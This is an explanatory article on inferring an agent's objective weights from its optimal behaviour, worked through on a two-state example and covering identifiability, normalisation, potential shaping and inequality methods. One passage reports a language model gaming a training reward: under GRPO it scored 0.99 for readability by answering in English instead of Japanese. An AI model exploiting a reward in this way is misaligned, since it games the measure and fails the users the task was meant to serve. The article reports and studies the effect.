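# Identifying an agent's objective weights from its optimal behaviour

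## Inferring what an agent values from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each step the agent takes, and the agent learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program.

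Often the observer knows what the agent cares about but not how much weight it gives each thing. Drivers like short trips, light traffic and safe roads, but a map doesn't show how many minutes a particular driver would give up for a safer route. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16–24%.

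Fitted preferences can improve recommendations without being the drivers' real ones, though. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate an agent can use false preferences, as long as they produce the right behaviour. Understanding the agent requires its real preferences, and so, often, does predicting what it will do once circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely varied the rate, so past sales alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists whose work Rawat and Rust cite first recovered buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same buyers would respond to other rates.

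### Environment, policy and return

Most work on the problem models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, collects a reward and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives two steps from now is worth 2 now. The environment consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the reward.

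A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s, and it is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1.

An agent with several objectives collects a list of rewards at every step, one per objective. Adding up each objective separately gives the policy's return vector, whose entry for objective i is

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ]

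Here rᵢ(t) is the reward on objective i at step t, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The vector also depends on where the agent starts.

### A problem with two states

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, s0 and s1, two actions, a0 and a1, and two objectives. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50% chance of staying where it is and a 50% chance of moving to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. The rewards, with objective 1 first and objective 2 second, are:

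| State | Reward for a0 | Reward for a1 |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| s1 | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Suppose the agent starts in s0. The first step pays the s0 reward in full. At every later step the agent is equally likely to be in either state, and the discounts on those later steps add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Half of that total goes to each state. So the return from s0 is

V = 1.5 × (reward in s0) + 0.5 × (reward in s1)

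Lu and colleagues use Bellman equations, which write the return from a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. For s0 the equation is V(s0) = r(s0) + 0.5 × [0.5 V(s0) + 0.5 V(s1)], and the right side for s1 is the same except that r(s1) replaces r(s0). Averaging the two equations gives r(s0) + r(s1) as the mean of V(s0) and V(s1). Substituting this mean into both equations gives 1.5 and 0.5 again.

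With two actions in each of two states, there are four deterministic policies. For example, P1 takes a1 in s0 and a0 in s1, and earns 1.5 × (5, 1) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (12.5, 2).

| Policy | Action in s0 | Action in s1 | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | a1 | a0 | 12.5 | 2 |
| P2 | a0 | a0 | 6.5 | 8 |
| P3 | a0 | a1 | 4 | 8.5 |
| P4 | a1 | a1 | 10 | 2.5 |

The example is simpler than most environments because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next, so each choice affects only the immediate reward. In most environments, an agent may accept a poor reward now to reach a better state later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard disentangling immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the field.

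### Weights, exchange rates and Pareto optimality

Which of the four policies is best depends on how much the agent cares about each objective. The usual way to express this is with weights, non-negative numbers w1 and w2 that turn a return vector into a single score:

score = w1 × V1 + w2 × V2

Choosing the policy with the highest score is called linear scalarisation. Other ways to combine objectives exist, but *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) says this one is "ubiquitous" despite its limitations because it is simple to compute with and the weights are easy to interpret. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the weights as an individual's private preferences. People who face the same environment with the same objectives can behave quite differently only because their weights differ.

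Applying the weights to each reward as it comes in gives the same result as applying them to the return vector at the end, because both calculations only multiply and add. An agent with fixed weights is therefore an ordinary agent with a single reward, w1 × r1 + w2 × r2. Much of the inverse reinforcement learning literature sets up its problem the same way. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) write the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known "features" of each state and action, and a policy's value as the weights times its expected feature counts. These feature counts are equivalent to the return vector, so results about linear rewards also apply to objective weights.

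Only the ratio of the weights affects behaviour. Weights of (1, 3) and (2, 6) rank every pair of policies identically, because doubling both weights doubles every score. The ratio w2/w1 is the agent's exchange rate, the number of units of objective 1 it values as much as one unit of objective 2. At an exchange rate of 3, the agent would give up anything less than 3 units of objective 1 to gain one unit of objective 2. The exchange rate depends on the units of measurement. If objective 1 is time saved, switching from minutes to hours divides the rate by 60 while the agent's preferences stay the same. A large weight on an objective is therefore not by itself evidence that the agent cares about it a lot.

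Some policies can be compared without knowing the weights. One policy dominates another if its return vector is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the return vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. In the table above, moving from any row to another gains on one objective and loses on the other, so all four policies are Pareto-optimal if the agent must act deterministically. Letting the agent randomise makes more policies available, and some of these may dominate the original four. For example, if the agent takes a0 a quarter of the time in s0 and always in s1, its average reward in s0 is (4, 2) and its return is 1.5 × (4, 2) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (11, 3.5). This is higher than P4's return on both objectives, so P4 is no longer Pareto-optimal.

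If both weights are positive, the policy with the highest score is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would score even higher.

### Running the problem backwards

The inverse problem can now be put exactly. The observer knows the environment, the rewards on each objective and the agent's policy π, and wants the weights. The candidates are the weights for which

w1 V1(π) + w2 V2(π) ≥ w1 V1(π′) + w2 V2(π′) for every available policy π′

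All the weights that pass make up the consistent set. In the example, the observer might watch an agent take a1 in s0 and a0 in s1, recognise P1, and ask which exchange rates make (12.5, 2) the best return on offer. (Comparing totals from one starting state can overlook a bad choice in a state the agent never reaches. Here the agent keeps visiting both states, so the issue does not arise.)

The inequality assumes that the agent chooses the best policy for its weights. Skalse and Abate call this kind of assumption a behavioural model, and stress that every inference from behaviour to reward needs one. The simplest behavioural model is perfect optimality. This is often unrealistic for people, who make mistakes and have limited information, so researchers also use models in which the agent only tends to prefer better actions.

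The question predates machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) sought every performance index for which a given rule for steering a system is optimal. He considered only linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs, so the unknowns were the cost coefficients, which play much the same role as weights. He derived explicit conditions for a given rule to be optimal, without assuming that a suitable cost existed. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues mention Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on one-off choices and Sargent's 1978 study of firms' demand for labour over time.

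Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), Russell asked what reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of its environment. An observer who has seen the agent in only one environment therefore has less to go on than Russell had in mind. Russell offered no algorithm. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first ones in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used linear inequalities to characterise all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and found that there are usually a great many, a problem they called "degeneracy".

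The simplest case of degeneracy is a reward that never changes. Suppose the agent receives 1 at every step, whatever it does. Its return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5. Every policy earns 2, so every policy is optimal, and the constant reward fits whatever behaviour the observer sees. It fits P1, and it also fits P3, which does the opposite of P1 in both states. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour. It corresponds to the weights w1 = w2 = 0, which is why at least one weight has to be positive.

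Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem. A version of another construction in Cao and colleagues gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the agent took in each state and 0 for any other. The observed policy is then the only optimal one, but the observer has learned nothing, because the reward only restates the policy. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that many objectives can account for the same behaviour in inverse optimisation, the wider family of methods that infer an objective from a decision.

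Knowing the objectives in advance greatly narrows the possible rewards. To reproduce the made-up reward for P1, the weights would have to give a0 in s0 a reward of zero, so w1 + 5 × w2 = 0, which non-negative weights satisfy only if both are zero. An unrestricted reward in the example has four unknown numbers, one for each action in each state, whereas with known objectives only the exchange rate is unknown. But the exchange rate can be any non-negative number, and one of the four deterministic policies has the highest score at each rate. Since there are infinitely many rates and only four policies, at least one policy must be best for infinitely many rates.

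### What more data would settle

An observer can be unsure about the weights for two quite different reasons, and only one of them goes away with more data.

The first is an estimation problem, in which the observer has not seen enough of the agent to know its policy. Cao and colleagues estimate the policy by computing the fraction of visits to each state on which the agent took each action. If the agent keeps returning to every state, these fractions converge on the true probabilities. Suppose the agent takes a1 on each of 10 visits to s0. An agent that takes a0 5% of the time would also have about a 60% chance of taking a1 on all 10 visits, so the observer cannot yet say that the policy is deterministic. Over 100 visits, that chance falls to 0.6%.

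The second reason remains even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. Rawat and Rust describe the calculation of optimal behaviour as a function from the reward, the transition probabilities and the discount factor to a policy. They ask whether this function can be run in reverse to give a unique answer, which it cannot without further restrictions. A quantity is identified if perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine it. If a range of exchange rates all make P1 optimal, observing ten thousand visits to s0 instead of a hundred does not narrow that range.

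The usual checks on an algorithm's output can miss errors in the inferred weights. Arora and Doshi discuss inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the agent's own policy and the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward. The error is zero whenever the two policies are the same, which can happen even when the inferred weights are very different from the agent's. A program that reports one set of weights must also choose it from all the sets consistent with the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's heuristics favour the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to think its actual weights are the ones this method selects.

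## Deciding which exchange rates can be recovered at all

Before computing any weights, an observer has to decide which questions about them can be answered from the agent's behaviour. Some cannot, including the most natural one, how strongly the agent cares about an objective.

Since only the ratios between the weights affect behaviour, k objectives yield at most k − 1 independent exchange rates. With three objectives, the observer may be able to learn w2/w1 and w3/w1, and w3/w2 then follows by division. Researchers usually fix the scale by making the weights sum to 1, as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* does. This convention turns weights of (2, 1, 4) into roughly (0.29, 0.14, 0.57) without changing their ratios.

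Two drivers with the same exchange rates choose the same routes even if one is desperate for a good trip and the other barely cares. Random choices don't reveal the difference on their own either, because larger weights have the same effect on behaviour as less randomness.

### Units and normalisation

Suppose the agent in the two-state problem has weights (2, 1), an exchange rate of 0.5. Dividing the weights by 2 gives (1, 0.5), so P1 scores 12.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 13.5, ahead of P4 at 11.25, P2 at 10.5 and P3 at 8.25. If we measure objective 2 in units ten times larger, P1's return vector becomes (12.5, 0.2), and the weight on objective 2 has to rise from 0.5 to 5 to keep the score at 13.5. The new weight also leaves the other three scores unchanged. The same agent therefore gives objective 1 twice the weight of objective 2 in the old units, but gives objective 2 five times the weight of objective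 1 in the new units.

Normalising the objectives also changes their units. The table shows this agent's weights under four conventions, scaled to sum to 1 in each.

| How the observer measures the objectives | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Objective 2 in units ten times larger | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Each objective rescaled so the four policies span 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Each objective divided by its standard deviation over the four policies | 0.68 | 0.32 |

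The third row depends on which policies the observer includes. The returns on objective 1 span 8.5, from 4 to 12.5, and those on objective 2 span 6.5. Without P3, both spans would be 6 and the weights would go back to 0.67 and 0.33. Two studies that each normalise their own data can therefore report different weights for the same agent, or the same weights for different agents.

Normalisation also affects language model training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, GRPO adds them up before standardising the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the rewards with the larger spread then dominate training. In their toy case, two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and their formula gives correlations with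 the training signal of about 0.2 and 0.98 respectively. When they trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model scored 0.99 for readability by answering in English.

MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward separately before adding them. In the toy case, both correlations become about 0.71. Either method could fairly be said to give the two rewards equal weight, but in the original units, a unit of the second reward is worth one unit of the first under GRPO and a fifth of a unit under MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also recalculates the standard deviations for each prompt's group of outputs, so its exchange rate in the original units can vary from prompt to prompt.

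*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) keeps the differences in scale between the components of a robot's training signal. It divides all the components by one common number, because standardising each separately would erase their relative sizes. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids the issue by replacing weights with constraints, one for each objective, that don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

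The safest way to report recovered weights is as an exchange rate with its units, such as minutes per dollar. Transport researchers do this when they estimate the value of time, the money a traveller would pay to save an hour. Even so, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) sets conditions for interpreting such estimates, including a correctly specified scale normalisation and a correct list of the routes the traveller could have taken.

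### Objectives that move together

An agent prefers policy π to policy π′ when

w1 × [V1(π) − V1(π′)] + w2 × [V2(π) − V2(π′)] + … > 0

Only differences between return vectors appear in this sum. If a change to the weights leaves the sum the same for every pair of available policies, no choice among those policies can reveal that change.

Suppose the observer adds a third objective to the two-state problem, equal to the sum of the first two. A transport planner might do this by listing time saved on the bus, time saved on foot and total time saved. P1 and P2 both earn 14.5 on the new objective, and P3 and P4 both earn 12.5. The score is now

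w1 V1 + w2 V2 + w3 (V1 + V2) = (w1 + w3) V1 + (w2 + w3) V2

Behaviour depends only on the ratio (w2 + w3)/(w1 + w3). Weights of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both give P1 a score of 27, and they give the same score as each other for every other policy too. The agent puts no weight on the total in the first case and none on objective 2 in the second, but neither description is more correct because both describe the same preferences.

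An observer can still draw some conclusions about the individual weights, but cannot find a single value for each. If the combined ratio is 0.5 and no weight is negative, the possible weights range from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), up to scale. Objective 1 therefore has at least half of the total weight.

A general check is to take one policy as a reference, subtract its return vector from all the others and write the differences as the rows of a matrix. The rank r of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the policies' returns differ, and behaviour can determine at most r − 1 exchange rates. Deterministic policies are enough, since randomising only produces averages of their return vectors. In the three-objective example, the differences from P1 are (−6, 6, 0), (−8.5, 6.5, −2) and (−2.5, 0.5, −2). The third number in each row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2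 and there is one exchange rate to find.

At rank 1, no exchange rate can be recovered. If every minute saved comes with the same gain in safety, the same route is best under all positive weights on speed and safety. An objective's weight also cannot be recovered if all policies earn the same return on that objective, because changing the weight doesn't change which policy is optimal.

Knowing the objectives in advance rules out further ambiguities. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study inferring several unknown objectives from a person's comparisons, where the person may also call two options incomparable. In their model, the probability of each answer depends on the sum and the spread of the differences across objectives. Swapping two objectives changes neither, so an observer can't tell from the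 answers which objective is which.

### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Observing the agent in another environment might separate its weights on speed and safety, but no environment could separate its weights on a total and the parts of that total. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) draws this distinction for rewards in general. It calls two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Ambiguity between equivalent rewards is "representational", because they are different ways of writing the same incentives, while ambiguity that another environment could resolve is "experimental".

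Amin and Singh study an agent that acts forever, with rewards that depend only on the state and are discounted by a factor γ per step. They prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it in every state, always gives an equivalent reward. A constant c at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. They then write each reward in a standard form by shifting its lowest value to 0 and scaling its highest to 1, so that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two rewards are equivalent exactly when their standard forms match, so scale and shift are the only representational ambiguities in this setting, apart from a special problem with constant rewards.

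A constant reward fits any behaviour, so an indifferent agent can act exactly like an agent with real preferences. A method that always recognised the indifferent agent would then misjudge the one with preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only when the true reward isn't constant.

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental unidentifiability with an agent that takes the shortest path to one square of a grid, x, from wherever it starts. x may be the only rewarding square, or another square, y, may also give a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Moving the walls can show which is true, and they give an algorithm for choosing which environments to try.

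For objective weights, the common scale is a representational ambiguity, and so is the split between a total and its parts. The range of exchange rates that make P1 optimal is an experimental ambiguity.

Unlike a change of unit, adding a constant to an objective doesn't require the weights to change. In the two-state problem, adding 10 per step to objective 2 adds 20 to every policy's return on it, and the weights can stay the same. But the shift does change each objective's share of the total score, so that share is no guide to how much the agent values the objective. With weights of (1, 0.5), objective 2 contributes 1 of P1's 13.5 points (about 7%) before the shift and 11 of 23.5 (47%) after it.

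### When a constant matters

Adding a constant to the reward can change behaviour if the agent controls how long the episode lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step means it gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal and keep collecting points. Tasks that never end or that always last the same number of steps don't have this problem.

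A shift of this kind can make an inferred exchange rate wrong. Suppose an agent can finish in 2 steps with returns of (6, 2) or in 5 steps with returns of (3, 4), without discounting, and chooses the first. At an exchange rate of r, the short episode is worth 6 + 2r and the long one 3 + 4r, so the choice implies that r is at most 1.5. If the observer mistakenly records an extra point per step for objective 1, the returns become (8, 2) and (8, 4), and the same choice seems to imply that the agent puts no value on objective 2. In tasks like this, the observer has to establish the zero point of every objective as well as its units.

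### Potential shaping

A much larger family of changes also leaves the optimal policies alone. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The next step cancels γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the potential of the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that shaping preserves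 the optimal policies.

In the two-state problem, let Φ be 4 in s0 and 0 in s1. A step from s0 adds −2 if the agent stays and −4 if it moves, an average of −3. A step from s1 adds 0 or 2, an average of 1. The return from s0 therefore changes by 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 for all four policies.

A constant shift is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state. With γ = 0.5 and Φ = −2, every step gains 1 point. If episodes can end, however, the definition requires Φ to be 0 in the states where they end, so Φ can't be a constant other than 0, which is why the constant shift matters in Knox and colleagues' example.

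Potential shaping is a serious problem for someone inferring an unknown reward, because each choice of Φ gives another reward that fits. It is less of a problem when the objectives are known. If the designer has shaped one of them, all its returns shift together and the weights do not change. But if an objective is only a shaping term, behaviour contains no information about its weight. A bonus for moving towards a charger with a matching penalty for moving away can have this form, in which case the agent would act the same whether the objective's weight was 0 or 1,000.

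The cancellation works only if the γ in the formula is the agent's own discount factor. If the designer uses 0.5 and the agent discounts at 0.9, each later visit to a state with a positive potential lowers the agent's total discounted reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned at one discount factor may therefore lead to the wrong policies at another. This problem doesn't arise in environments like the two-state problem, where the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

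### Whether the remaining ambiguity matters

After all this, a range of exchange rates may still fit. Whether that is a problem depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. Skalse and colleagues give a test for this. Let f be the rule that turns a reward into data, and let g be the rule that turns a reward into whatever the observer wants to compute. The data are sufficient for that use if

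f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. In words, any two rewards that produce the same data must also give the same result in use. The observer can then work with any reward that fits.

Suppose the observer has seen the agent follow P1. Exchange rates of 0.2 and 0.9 both make P1 the best policy:

| Exchange rate | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
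| 0.9 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 11.65 | 12.25 |

The ambiguity is harmless if the observer wants a policy that is optimal for the agent in this same environment, since P1 is optimal under both rates. But this use does not require inferring any weights, because the observer could have copied the agent.

Suppose that P1 becomes unavailable and the observer wants to predict what the agent would choose instead. At a rate of 0.2 the agent would choose P4, which takes a1 in both states, while at 0.9 it would choose P2, which takes a0 in both. Both rates fit the same data, so the data aren't sufficient to predict this choice. Skalse and Abate prove that, for unrestricted rewards, optimal behaviour is guaranteed to determine the full ranking of policies only in an environment with one state and two actions.

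An agent's behaviour may not reveal even the full list of optimal policies. At an exchange rate of 1, P1 and P2 tie at 14.5, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of P1 behaves just like one that strictly prefers P1. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for optimal policies therefore applies only if the agent sometimes takes each action that is tied for best.

Using the weights in a new environment is riskier still. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward can depend on the next state, changing the transition probabilities in even one state removes any guarantee. Suppose the agent moves half the time. An action that always gives a reward of 5 then has the same average reward as one that gives 10 when the agent moves and 0 when it stays. If the agent starts moving 90% of the time, the averages become 5 and 9. An observer who already knows the reward from each objective avoids this problem, but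 is still uncertain about the exchange rate.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test is often hard to carry out and gives only a yes or a no, so a use fails even if the rewards that fit the evidence disagree by a trivial amount. They propose measuring the largest error that the ambiguity could cause in the intended use. In their example, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of item at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An observer has six pieces of evidence about her preferences and has to estimate how much she prefers one policy to another. The true difference in return is 0.39, but the values that fit the evidence allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the observer can't tell which policy she prefers. Guessing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary set of values that fits, as most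 existing methods do, could lead to an error as large as 1.64.

These figures also depend on a choice of scale, because Lazzati and Metelli only consider rewards between 0 and 1. With no limit on the rewards, doubling Alice's values would double the strength of her preference. To find the largest possible error, the observer needs the two extremes of the consistent set, so an algorithm that returns a single set of weights isn't enough.

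## Working out every weighting that fits an observed policy

An observer can find the two extremes of the consistent set by comparing the agent's policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, this takes 30 comparisons, one for each action the agent could have taken in some state and didn't. Comparing it with every other deterministic policy would take more than a million, and the number of policies grows too fast for that to be practical. The single-state comparisons are enough because a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would raise its score. Ng and Russell used this fact in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to characterise all the rewards that fit a policy.

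### Why single changes are enough

Start with an agent that has a single reward r and follows a deterministic policy π. Its score from state s satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ × (average of V over the states that π(s) leads to)

Suppose the agent takes a different action a in s, just once, and then goes back to π. Its score is now

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the states that a leads to)

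The condition for π to be optimal is that V(s) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

An optimal policy has to meet this condition. If some Q(s, a) were higher than V(s), the agent could do better by taking a whenever it was in s. A policy π that meets the condition is also optimal, though this is less obvious because a rival policy π′ might differ from π in many states at once. Following π′ for one step and then returning to π can't beat π, because the condition rules out any gain from a single change. Following π′ for two steps can't beat following it for one, because the second step is again a single change from wherever the first one led. The same argument covers any finite number of steps. The later the agent returns to π, the less the rewards after the return matter, because they are discounted. With γ = 0.5, rewards after the tenth step carry less than 0.1% of their original weight.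 Following π′ forever therefore can't beat π either.

The same condition can be written for all states at once. Let v be the column of scores, r_π the column of immediate rewards under π, and P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The Bellman equation becomes v = r_π + γ P_π v, which gives v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π, where I is the identity matrix. If r_a and P_a are the rewards and transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, then π is optimal exactly when

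(r_π − r_a) + γ (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π ≥ 0 for every action a

with the inequality holding in every row. The first term is what the agent gains immediately by taking its own action instead of a, and the second is what it gains later by ending up in better states.

Ng and Russell's theorem covers rewards that depend only on the state. The first term is then zero, and dividing by γ leaves (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives this inequality line by line. In the two-state problem, the second term is zero instead, because both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

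### One inequality for each alternative

When the observer knows the objectives, the same calculation works with return vectors. Let q(s, a) be the return vector from taking a once in s and following π afterwards. Each alternative action a then gives one inequality:

w1 × [q1(s, π(s)) − q1(s, a)] + w2 × [q2(s, π(s)) − q2(s, a)] ≥ 0

The observer can compute both brackets, so the weights are the only unknowns. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for any number of objectives.

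Take P2, which chooses a0 in both states. Its return vector is (6.5, 8) from s0 and (15.5, 4) from s1. The average of the two is (11, 6), so after discounting, the agent can expect (5.5, 3) from the next step onwards whatever it does now. Adding the immediate rewards gives the following:

| State | Return from a0 (P2's action) | Return from a1 | Inequality | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | (6.5, 8) | (10.5, 4) | −4 w1 + 4 w2 ≥ 0 | at least 1 |
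| s1 | (15.5, 4) | (10.5, 5) | 5 w1 − w2 ≥ 0 | at most 5 |

P2 is therefore optimal for every exchange rate from 1 to 5, and for no others.

The numbers 1 and 5 are how many units of objective 1 the agent gives up for each unit of objective 2 it gains. In s0, choosing a0 over a1 loses 4 units of objective 1 and gains 4 units of objective 2, a ratio of 1. In s1, choosing a1 over a0 loses 5 units of objective 1 and gains 1 unit of objective 2, a ratio of 5. An agent makes the trade if its exchange rate is higher than the ratio and refuses if its exchange rate is lower. If the two are equal, it may do either.

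| Policy | Price of 1 in s0 | Price of 5 in s1 | Exchange rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | refuses | refuses | 0 to 1 |
| P2 | pays | refuses | 1 to 5 |
| P3 | pays | pays | 5 or more |

(P4 refuses the price of 1 but pays the price of 5, which no exchange rate explains.)

The environment offers only these two exchange rates, so an observer can learn only whether the agent's own rate is above or below each one. Agents with rates of 1.01 and 4.99 behave identically, although one values objective 2 almost five times as much as the other. An agent with a rate of 0.99 acts differently in s0 from one with a rate of 1.01, even though their preferences are nearly the same.

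For any problem with two objectives, the observer can go through the alternatives one at a time:

- If the agent's action gains on objective 2 and loses on objective 1, the price it paid is a lower limit on its exchange rate.
- If the action gains on objective 1 and loses on objective 2, the price it refused is an upper limit.
- If the action is at least as good on both objectives, it says nothing about the rate.
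- If the action is worse on both, no positive weights can explain it.

The exchange rates that fit the policy range from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. If the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit, no exchange rate fits. In that case, the only linear reward that fits may be zero everywhere, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves.

In most environments, the trade-off ratio (units of objective 1 lost per unit of objective 2 gained) also depends on what happens later. Suppose that a1 in s0 always kept the agent in s0. P2 never takes that action, so its returns would still be (6.5, 8), but a1 would now lead to (5, 1) + 0.5 × (6.5, 8) = (8.25, 5). Choosing a0 instead would lose 1.75 units of objective 1 and gain 3 units of objective 2, so the ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.58. For an agent following P3, which acts differently in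 s1, the ratio for the same choice would be about 0.92. The observer therefore has to compute the ratios from the policy the agent follows.

### Corners, edges and facets

With w1 on the horizontal axis and w2 on the vertical axis, each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a line through the origin. The weight vectors that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, which contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them. The cone for P2 is the wedge between the directions (1, 1) and (1, 5). The wedges for P1, P2 and P3 are about 45, 34 and 11 degrees wide, and together they cover all the non-negative weights.

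The width of a wedge depends on the shape of the set of achievable returns. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, when randomised policies are included, this set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents. Every corner is the return vector of a deterministic policy. In the two-state problem, the set is a parallelogram with the four policies at its corners, and the Pareto front runs along two of its edges, from P1 to P2 and from P2 to P3.

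Moving along the first edge loses 6 units of objective 1 and gains 6 of objective 2. Moving along the second loses 2.5 and gains 0.5. The slopes, measured as units of objective 1 lost per unit of objective 2 gained, are therefore 1 and 5 again. They match the earlier values because, as Li and colleagues also prove, neighbouring corners differ by a single action in a single state, except in cases that almost never occur.

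For any weights, all return vectors with the same score lie on a straight line. Higher scores lie on lines further out, and the best policy's return vector is the last point of the parallelogram that the line touches as it moves outwards. If that point is a corner, the line can tilt a little and still touch it last, so a range of exchange rates fits. If the agent's return lies partway along an edge, the line must run along that edge, so only one exchange rate fits.

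Suppose the agent always takes a0 in s1 but takes a0 sometimes and a1 at other times in s0, so that it mixes P1 and P2. Both actions must then be optimal in s0. Taking a1 implies a rate of at most 1 and taking a0 implies a rate of at least 1, so the rate is exactly 1. An even mix earns (9.5, 5), which scores 14.5 at that rate, the same as P1 and P2. The rate is 1 whether the agent takes a0 in s0 10% or 90% of the time.

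Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an agent minimising its long-run average costs can reach any point on an edge by randomising in just one state. How often it chooses each action in that state may not match how far along the edge the point lies. For example, if the policy at one end of the edge visits the state three times as often as the policy at the other end, then by their formula the agent has to choose the first policy's action 75% of the time in that state to reach the halfway point.

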